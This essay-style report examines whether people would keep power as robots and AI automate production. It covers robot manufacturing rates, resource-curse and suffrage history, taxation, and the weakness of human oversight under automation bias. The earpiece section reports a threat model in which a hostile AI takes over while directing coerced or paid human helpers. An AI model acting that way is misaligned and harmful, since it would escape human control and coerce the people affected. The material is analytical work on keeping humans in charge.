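In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI in April, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. This trend may not last, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Factories also built about 570,000 robotic arms, the older machines that weld cars and assemble electronics, but their production doubles only about every eight years.

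Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned a factory where 100 people would supervise robots building other robots. The company hoped to need only 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, once output reached $300 million a year. Factories with very few staff now exist in several industries, though Cotra notes that even in almost fully automated ones, someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee expects factories to keep using people for this, because a cheap robot bolted to the floor and a person who brings it boxes of parts often cost less than a robot that can walk.

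Factories that build humanoid robots still need many human workers. The American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant and plans to employ 500 people there to make 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that building 10 million a year would require about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 workers to construct them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

The supply of parts also limits robot production. A robot's motors spin fast but weakly, so most joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid uses six reducers of one common type. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all. Denain and Rivière expect the supply to grow, since reducers are much easier to make than chips.

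They also think that if useful robots appeared at the end of 2027 and everybody wanted one, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Building the 100 million at the bottom of Lee's range would then take ten years at a steady 10 million a year, or about three years if production kept doubling annually. Manufacturing capacity therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's ten-year forecast, but that timetable can be met only if the robots become useful very soon and don't keep breaking down.

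The NASA team's development plan, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has three stages. Robots would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, and then from individual motors, gears and chips. In the last stage, they would build the machines that make those components. Today's robot factories do some of the first two stages with human help, but nobody has built one that can do the third on its own.

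Chip-making still needs human work, but exactly how much is hard to say. In modern factories, overhead carriers move wafers without human help, and Lee supposes that most routine tasks are already automatic. People are still needed to fix machines that break, including on the night shift. But Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, and Cotra would like someone to record which steps people do and which robots do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

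### An industrial explosion

If machines ever reached full closure, they could multiply quickly. Binder estimated how quickly in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (also published as *AI Industrial Takeoff*). He notes that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, while people closer to AI development, such as Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought (2025), tend to expect far more.

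Binder works out how fast an economy's equipment could reproduce itself if it needed no labour. He starts with American statistics that divide the economy into 398 industries and record what each one buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

In a simplified example, machines worth 100 units make 80 units of new machines a year, while 10 units wear out. The stock grows by 70 percent a year and doubles in about 16 months. If half the output goes instead to bread, houses and other things for people, the machines make only 40 units of new machines a year. Growth falls to 30 percent, and doubling takes more than two and a half years.

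Binder concludes that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with existing production methods. This is surprisingly close to the lunar factory's rate of one copy of itself per working year, given how different the two groups' methods were. He accepts that today's economy could not reach this rate immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little metal and machinery.

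The estimate begins after machines have replaced all human labour, so it assumes what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar criticism, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

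The doubling time helps to show how long people would have to react. Suppose one thousandth of an economy became self-sufficient and doubled every year while the rest stood still. It would take ten years to equal the rest. For most of that time it would be small enough for people to tax, regulate or close, provided someone recognised that it was self-sufficient. If half the economy became self-sufficient at about the same time, because every firm had installed the same robots, people would not have those years to react.

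### A thousand people with earpieces

People could lose most of their veto even if the machines were not self-sufficient. Cotra suspects that conditions weaker than full self-sufficiency would matter more to governments. The machines might need only a few people, or they might need people with no particular training, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions.

Lee thinks such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Lee and Cotra disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions more likely, because a job at a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile even if robots do 99 percent of it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers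 to count them and publish the number as it falls.

A strike becomes much harder to win when the machines no longer need trained workers. Suppose they need 1,000 engineers and the region has 1,200. The strike works if 201 engineers refuse to work. Now suppose the machines need 1,000 people of any kind, and the region has 500,000 healthy adults. At least 499,001 of them would have to refuse, because any 1,000 who needed the money could break the strike.

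The fewer people the machines need, the easier those people are to organise and to control. Tens of millions of workers would struggle to agree, but there are too many of them to bribe or guard. A thousand could meet in one hall and vote to strike, but whoever ran the machines could also pay each of them a fortune or hold them captive. Cotra worries that a hostile AI would then need only a few coerced people or willing helpers.

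Many warehouse workers already wear headsets and follow spoken instructions from software about which shelf to go to and how many boxes to pick up. They do it for wages, and in a region where machines grew the food, an AI could offer food instead. This is a reason to doubt Lee's belief, or at least hope, that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece.

Cotra writes that AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work. They would need to be fully self-sufficient to survive without people, but not to rule them. Slave owners depended on their slaves for almost everything, yet this seldom set the slaves free, because those who refused to work could be killed.

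Lee's scattered jobs give people some protection. If the machines need one person at each of 5,000 sites, and one site supplies something no other can, the person there could eventually stop work at the other sites by refusing to do the job, as long as nobody else nearby would put on the earpiece. A quartz mine like those at Spruce Pine might be such a site, though the chip factories would first have to use up their stored quartz.

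## Do rulers look after people whose work they do not need?

If machines could run the mines, mills and power stations alone, people could no longer bargain by refusing to work. Whether they also lost their say in government, or their food, would depend on why governments and owners look after them now. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe "gradual disempowerment", and Drago and Laine, who describe an "intelligence curse", both assume that rulers serve people largely because they need their labour, taxes and military service. Every state so far has needed at least one of the three. The closest test comes from states funded by oil, because an oil field can pay for much of a government while employing very few people.

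### Governments that live on oil

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to estimate how well a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic its government was five years later. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and adjusted for income, religion, the earlier score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

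When oil exports rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ, the predicted score fell by 0.49 points. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that started exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the predicted loss was 0.93 points if income was $800 a head and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

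Ross tested several explanations for oil's effect. Governments with oil money can tax people less, so people may demand less in return. They can also buy support or pay for more soldiers. When he added figures on taxes to the equation, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Government spending and military budgets each accounted for 6 or 7 percent. No single factor explained most of the effect.

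Countries that exported food or other farm products showed no such loss of democracy. This fits the idea that rulers respect people whose work they need, since farming employs many more people than oil does. But farm exports also earn less surplus income, and most of the money goes to farmers and merchants instead of the state, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of labour.

Ross reported in a footnote that when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time, he could no longer distinguish the effect of oil from chance. Countries with oil might be undemocratic for some other reason, such as their history.

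Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this problem with data going back to 1800. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in eight countries and in the same direction in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests of up to 163 countries found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy.

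Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and raised two objections. First, most of those two centuries are uninformative, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918. Second, showing that oil countries became somewhat more democratic isn't enough if other countries democratized much faster. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers.

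This later effect still appears when each country is compared with itself over time, but its estimated size depends on when it is assumed to begin. If it begins in 1980, one standard deviation more oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy within the oil countries after 1984.

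Andersen and Ross suggest that nationalisation explains the timing, though they say they cannot prove it. Oil fields needed few workers before the 1970s too, but foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the fields, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If they are right, the danger in a society run by machines may come less from industries that need few people than from a ruler who receives the income directly.

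Later reviews have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. A statistical summary of 29 studies, cited in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. Ross concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, but that studies disagree about whether it weakens existing democracies. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) attributes what looks like a global pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. The first study partly supports this, because the effect of oil it found fell by about 60 percent when Ross treated the Arabian Peninsula as a special case. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but it also finds substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule.

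This is some reassurance for people in a democracy that automates its vital functions, but very little for people in a dictatorship. However, democracy scores measure how people choose and restrain their rulers, not whether people have enough to eat.

### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. All its men had the vote by 1898 and its women by 1913, more than half a century before it found a large oil field in 1969. It saves its oil income in a public fund, worth roughly $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Anyone who thinks institutions matter more than incentives can point out that Norway's politicians controlled a fortune and did not use it to avoid answering to voters.

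The opposite reading is that Norway never stopped needing its people. Most adults work and pay high taxes, and the country conscripts both men and women. Norway's example shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not what would happen if the windfall replaced the workers.

The Gulf monarchies are a better test of that point. Their rulers look after citizens whose work they hardly need. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates charge their citizens no personal income tax, and for decades have given many of them government jobs with light duties, along with free health care and schooling. In January 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia, the emir of Kuwait granted every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free staple foods for more than a year, officially to mark two national anniversaries.

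This kind of generosity does not give people control. In May 2024 another emir suspended Kuwait's elected parliament for up to four years. Citizens kept their welfare benefits, but parliament had been their main means of defending them.

Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have no vote and much weaker rights than citizens. The state needs foreign labourers as a group, but a ruler can send any one of them home and hire another, so being needed gives each of them little protection. Citizenship, family ties and the fear of unrest seem to explain the difference in rights better than work does.

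Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, shows how badly people can fare without those protections. At the height of its oil boom, around 2008, its average income was close to that of some European countries, yet roughly one child in ten died before the age of five.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

If elites extended the vote only because they needed or feared ordinary people, they might take it back once they no longer did. The best-known argument that they acted out of fear is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), which presents the vote as a solution to a problem of trust.

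Suppose the poor could gain 40 units by revolting, but are organised enough to do it in only one year out of ten. The rich promise them 10 units a year not to revolt. The poor expect the rich to pay this year and stop when the danger passes, so over ten years the promise is worth only 10 units to them, less than they would gain by revolting. If they have the vote, they can insist on the payment every year and collect 100. The rich would rather pay 100 than lose everything, so they share power.

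British history offers some support. The Swing Riots of 1830 did not save farm labourers from threshing machines, but they may have helped to change parliament. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that constituencies closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year, but most labourers still could not vote, so the rich conceded much less than the simple model suggests.

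Other scholars emphasise war. Mass armies needed millions of willing men, and governments found it awkward to conscript people who could not vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, to many servicemen as young as 19, and to most women over 30. But women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war, and French women, who worked in munitions factories during the First World War, did not get it until 1944.

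Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that elites did not have to be threatened to extend the vote. When few people vote, politicians win by doing favours for those voters. With a larger electorate, they have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as sewers and clean water. Part of the British elite wanted these for its growing, unhealthy cities, so it could gain by letting others vote.

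In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski (2009) compared suffrage reforms around the world and found that poorer men generally won the vote when unrest threatened the elite, while women more often got it because parties hoped for their support. In an automated society, unrest would no longer threaten the elite if machines could put down any revolt, but parties could still extend the vote to gain supporters as long as they competed for office.

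Mass conscription is thought to have helped ordinary people win the vote, so it is encouraging that they kept the vote after conscription ended. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has since taken the vote from the classes of people who once filled its armies. However, those people still worked and paid taxes, so their rulers still needed them in other ways.

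People can also lose the vote while others depend on their work. Southern planters needed Black farm workers after the American Civil War as much as before it. Yet Louisiana used literacy and property tests, with exemptions for white men, to cut the number of Black voters on its rolls from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The workers had lost their federal protection and faced organised violence when they resisted, so they couldn't turn the demand for their labour into political power.

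### Pensioners

Pensioners seem to disprove the claim that people without work lose their influence. Public pensions cost OECD countries about 8 percent of national output on average. In 2024 the British government withdrew a winter fuel payment from most pensioners. After a year of public anger it restored the money to most of them, even though they had no work to withhold.

Pensioners' power may come from institutions, chiefly the vote and the legal right to a pension. It may also come from the support of the workers who pay for those pensions. A worker who votes to cut them might have to support his parents now and do without a pension himself later.

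Children have even closer ties to workers than pensioners do and will become workers, but they cannot vote. In Britain in 2023–24, 31 percent of children lived in relative poverty after housing costs, compared with 16 percent of pensioners. Some of the gap exists because pensioners have had decades to pay off their homes. Still, fewer children would be poor if family ties and future usefulness were enough to make rulers look after people.

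An institution can also give the people it supports the influence to protect it. Andrea Louise Campbell (2003), in *How Policies Make Citizens*, argues that the American pension system, Social Security, turned older people into one of the most politically active groups in the country by giving them free time, an income and something to defend. If all citizens received a share of what machines produced, they might organise in the same way.

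But an institution needs money. Russia's pensioners kept their votes and legal rights in the mid-1990s, but the state was failing to collect its taxes, and in 1996 many of them did not receive their pensions for months. Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter (2004) found that these pensioners ate less and bought less medicine.

Voting thus seems to strongly affect how a society divides its income, provided the state can collect the taxes. Today most of those taxes come from people who will need pensions one day, which gives them one reason to pay. The owner of ten thousand automated mills will not need a pension, and neither will the machines, so they would lack that reason. But if nobody worked, voters would no longer be divided between workers and pensioners. Nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position and could vote for the same thing.

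### The limits of these precedents

Every society in these examples still needed some people's work. The Gulf states buy their food and weapons from countries that rely on human workers, and pay foreigners to do the jobs their own citizens won't. Democracies that gave up conscription still taxed wages. Full automation would remove the need for labour, wage taxes and human soldiers at around the same time, and perhaps in every country. We can't tell from history whether rights that survived when rulers stopped needing one of these would survive if rulers needed none of them.

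The oil evidence is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. Income that doesn't depend on people probably makes it easier for a ruler to ignore them, at least if he could already do so. Nothing in the evidence supports the belief that a functioning democracy must fail once its people stop working, or that the vote would protect them if the police were machines that obeyed somebody else.

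### Wages, owners and taxes without work

Economists have no precedent to measure, so they have had to rely on models. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) supposes that computers can do all the work the economy needs. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, since no employer would pay more than that. People might still earn a living if computing were expensive, but workers' share of income would fall towards zero as the economy grew.

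Owners would receive the rest. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this would let inequality grow without its usual limit. Today a second tractor is of little use without a second driver, so as owners buy more tractors, each one earns less and drivers can ask for higher wages. If tractors drove themselves, owners could keep adding them without bidding up anyone's wage.

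Differences in saving would then grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families own equal shares in the mills and earn 10 percent a year. One spends all its earnings, while the other spends a tenth and reinvests the rest. After 25 years the second family is more than eight times as rich as the first. A third family that began with nothing and can no longer earn a wage has no way to start saving.

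Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, or on the income from it, could prevent extreme inequality. They argue that the tax would have to be global because capital can move to wherever taxes are low. This is less of an obstacle for food than for software, because wheat land, unlike a data centre, can't be moved abroad. The bread region could therefore tax its land by itself.

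Existing tax systems would work badly in such an economy. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in the average OECD country. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what could replace taxes on work in two stages. In the first, machines do the work but people still consume most of what the machines make, so governments can tax consumption, and owners who spend more pay more tax.

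In the second stage, machine-run businesses use most of the output to build more machines. Human consumption is then too small to tax, so governments would have to tax the machine economy directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to harvesting a renewable resource such as a fishery. If the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year, and people would accept a 5 percent return for waiting, they gain by letting it grow. When growth slows towards 5 percent, they should start to take more.

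This makes economic sense, but politically it depends on the kind of promise that Acemoglu and Robinson distrust. People would let the machines, or their owners, grow rich now in return for a large tax later, when the taxpayers would be much more powerful than the tax collector. A region that worried about this might prefer a smaller tax that starts immediately.

### A share in the mills, or a right to bread

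A government could also give people property in the machines instead of taxing their owners. Sam Altman proposed a version of this in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), though he heads OpenAI, one of the companies that would probably benefit most from delaying such a plan. Large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their value each year in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. All adult citizens would receive an equal portion of both. If citizens kept their shares, together they would own about 22 percent of an existing company after ten years and half after 28.

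The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they have no means of getting food, even when it is available. Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, after a harvest that Sen thought was only slightly smaller than usual. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept up. Most people get food by selling their labour, so on Sen's account a region could grow more wheat than ever and still have a famine if nobody needed its people's labour and they had nothing else to offer.

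A right to food itself is safer than a fixed payment when prices rise. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles about two thirds of the population to cheap grain, which the government has given away since 2023. Most recipients can claim 5 kilograms a month, enough for about a quarter of an adult's calories. The bread region could go further and license its mills on condition that the owners supplied residents with their usual 200 tonnes of bread a day, whatever it cost, before selling anything elsewhere.

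But a government that owned every mill would have an income that did not depend on its citizens, as the oil states did after nationalisation. Paying that income directly to people may reduce the danger, because they notice when it stops. Alaska has done this since 1982, from the earnings of a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker halved the yearly payment to about $1,000 to help fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full amount. In 2025, with Dunleavy still governor, each Alaskan received $1,000, far less than the formula in state law would have given them.

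## Does human supervision decide anything in practice?

A vote, or a legal right to food, protects people only if somebody acting for them can change what the machines do. Most plans for keeping people in charge therefore rely on human oversight, but the overseer may still decide very little. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, using a program that picked out the claims for them. The doctors officially made every decision but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the report. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for common, cheap tests.

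### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act describes in some detail what a supervisor must be able to do. Under the rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
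- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum decision time or number of staff, so a supervisor could have every power on the list without having time to use them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer is aware enough of automation bias.

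Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not food. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's reason for the entry, which is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt society. That reason applies at least as strongly to food. The recital takes its definition of digital infrastructure from a 2022 directive on essential services that also covers large-scale food production and distribution, so lawmakers could have taken a definition of food infrastructure from the same directive.

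A machine that makes food can still be high-risk as a product, for example if AI stops an industrial oven from burning someone. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Tractors already came under separate vehicle rules. All of these rules mainly protect people from being injured by a machine. They would probably not cover a program that planned a whole region's harvest, although its failure could hurt far more people than a faulty oven.

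Even for water and electricity, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the high-risk entry a "narrow gateway". In examples based on draft guidelines, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats a program that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It does not treat a program that warns a grid control centre of coming power cuts as high-risk, because the warning only adds to the options of the operator, who decides what to do.

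This reasoning assumes that the operator really decides. If he follows nearly every warning, the program in practice makes the decision, yet the Act's safeguard against automation bias doesn't apply to that program. The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. It classifies a program that detects anomalies on the grid to support shutdown decisions as high-risk, but not one that detects anomalies for an operator to check.

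Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. As a rule, a model already on sale by the applicable date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its maker changes the design significantly, so a waterworks could go on buying an old model for years.

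### Rules for the control room

The most practical official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine security agencies in seven countries, led by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. It covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's direct control of this equipment unless a person is involved, and to ensure that older automation or people can take over when AI fails. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

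In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also suggest that staff check a program's output against something independent of it, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own eyes and ears. This is more useful than telling operators to be careful, because it gives them a reason to disagree with the program. The agencies warn that people can lose manual skills, that false alarms can distract them, and that when AI controls equipment directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

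NERC sets reliability rules for North America's power grids. Its binding standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a certified person in every real-time control position and allows uncertified staff to do the work only under that person's direct supervision. A grid company covered by the standard therefore cannot leave a control position to a machine, but the standard does not specify how much the person there decides.

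ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how software can give the Texas grid's operators recommendations so that they can decide faster. But some very large electricity users have cut their demand within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* names data centres among the users that cause concern. When demand drops that fast, the certified operator can influence events only through settings that somebody chose beforehand.

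The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) reports that three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents on May 8, 2026. According to China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the guidelines sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and have the final say.

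China's guidelines include agriculture among their 19 fields of use, along with energy and transport. The European list omits farming, but China includes it mainly as a place to use more AI. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes a push for widespread adoption by 2027. A separate plan for the energy sector, translated by the American research centre CSET, anticipates breakthroughs in "intelligent power regulation". A farm manager under pressure to adopt AI might find it convenient to classify as many decisions as possible as ones that agents make alone.

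### How people treat a machine's advice

All these rules assume that a person with the right to overrule a machine will notice when to do it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, with discouraging results. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students use a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that pointed out most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, those students responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who watched the same gauges without the aid.

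Professionals make similar mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

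The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. They might have been more careful with real patients than in an experiment. But the region's control room would have fewer such experts every year, for the reason Bainbridge gave.

Training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. All of them received advice from a language model on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnosis, while the others scored 85 percent. The trial was small, but it suggests that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, does not always prevent it.

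In a study reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as from a fair one.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He thought the policies also did harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies blame the human overseers. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system, and let the public review the evidence. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism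 Forum, criticizes lawmakers for relying on human oversight with "no evidence that it actually works".

Human supervision helps in some conditions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People with AI did better than people alone, but the pair did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

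The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, a person and an AI working together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. In one study of bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. When the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

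These experiments suggest that it may be hard to keep a person in charge of human-level machines. As the machines improve, a supervisor who uses her own judgement may make ordinary decisions worse, so her employer has a reason to tell her to stop using it. But the experiments measured accuracy at a set task, not whether a supervisor would notice a machine pursuing the wrong goal, which may be the best reason to have a supervisor. They were also published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about the latest systems.

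Newer evidence suggests that people change how they supervise a system once they know it well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. The figures come from the company that sells the product, and they cover programming, where mistakes are usually easier to undo than in farming.

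### Nine seconds for each decision

Suppose one operator in the bread region supervises a machine that makes 400 decisions an hour, such as sending out a lorry, changing the settings of a mill or buying grain. He has nine seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, he can check 20 an hour, or one in twenty. Checking every decision would require 20 operators on every shift.

Suppose also that 1 percent of the decisions are bad, which makes four an hour. Even if the operator glances at all 400, he is likely to miss some of the bad ones because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

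He could instead check a random sample of 20 decisions an hour properly. He would then find a bad one about once every five hours and miss the other nineteen made in that time. Sampling is better for estimating how often the machine makes bad decisions than for catching them. If he checks 160 decisions in an eight-hour shift and finds nothing wrong, he can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.9 percent of the machine's decisions are bad. But as many as 60 of the 3,200 decisions it made during the shift could still be bad. And if the machine makes one disastrous decision a year, the chance that it falls in his sample is one in twenty.

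Alarms help him use his time better. Suppose a second program flags three of the four bad decisions each hour and 4 percent of the good ones, which is about 16. He can spend the full three minutes on each of the 19 alarms. About one in six is real, so he also has more reason to stay alert. But if the program flags 20 percent of the good decisions, he gets 82 alarms an hour and has only 44 seconds for each.

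In an emergency, alarms can come much faster. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or about one every 2.4 seconds. Alarms also tend to miss faults that their designers didn't think of.

A spending limit caps losses even if nobody can tell which decisions are bad. If the machine can spend no more than €20,000 an hour and nobody notices a fault for three hours, it can waste at most €60,000. The limit has to be enforced automatically. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the account involved had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to any automatic control. Before trading began,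 Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.

A budget cannot prevent some dangerous actions. Opening the wrong valve at a waterworks costs almost nothing, so the region would also need physical limits, for example on how much chlorine the machine may add or how much grain may leave a silo. Neither kind of limit would help if the machine failed to do something necessary, such as sow the wheat.

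An operator who spends three minutes on each decision can review 20 an hour. That time would do the most good on irreversible decisions, such as ploughing up a crop or emptying a silo. If there are no more than 20 of these an hour, the machine can wait for his approval on each one and carry out the rest without it. People have to write the rule that sorts the decisions, because a machine that sorts them also determines what its supervisor sees.

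A region whose food supply is run by a machine could test whether the human operator is deciding anything by planting known mistakes among the decisions sent for approval. Airports do this with their screeners, inserting false images of weapons into the pictures they see and counting how many they catch. If the region planted 20 mistakes in each shift and the operator caught 14, the operator would probably catch about 70 percent of similar real ones, but if the operator caught only two, the approvals would mean very little. Counting how often the operator overrules the machine wouldn't show this, because an operator who rarely does so might be approving everything out of habit, or the machine might nearly always be right.

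### Governing by goals, budgets and rules

People who expect humans to stay in charge can answer that nobody ought to review 400 decisions an hour. Parliaments don't check each pension payment, and company boards don't approve each sale. They set goals, budgets and rules, read reports on the results and replace managers who do badly. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do roughly this work. The region's parliament could require 200 tonnes of bread a day, at least 60 days of stored grain and at least 90 percent of each district's usual supply, and leave the rest to the machines.

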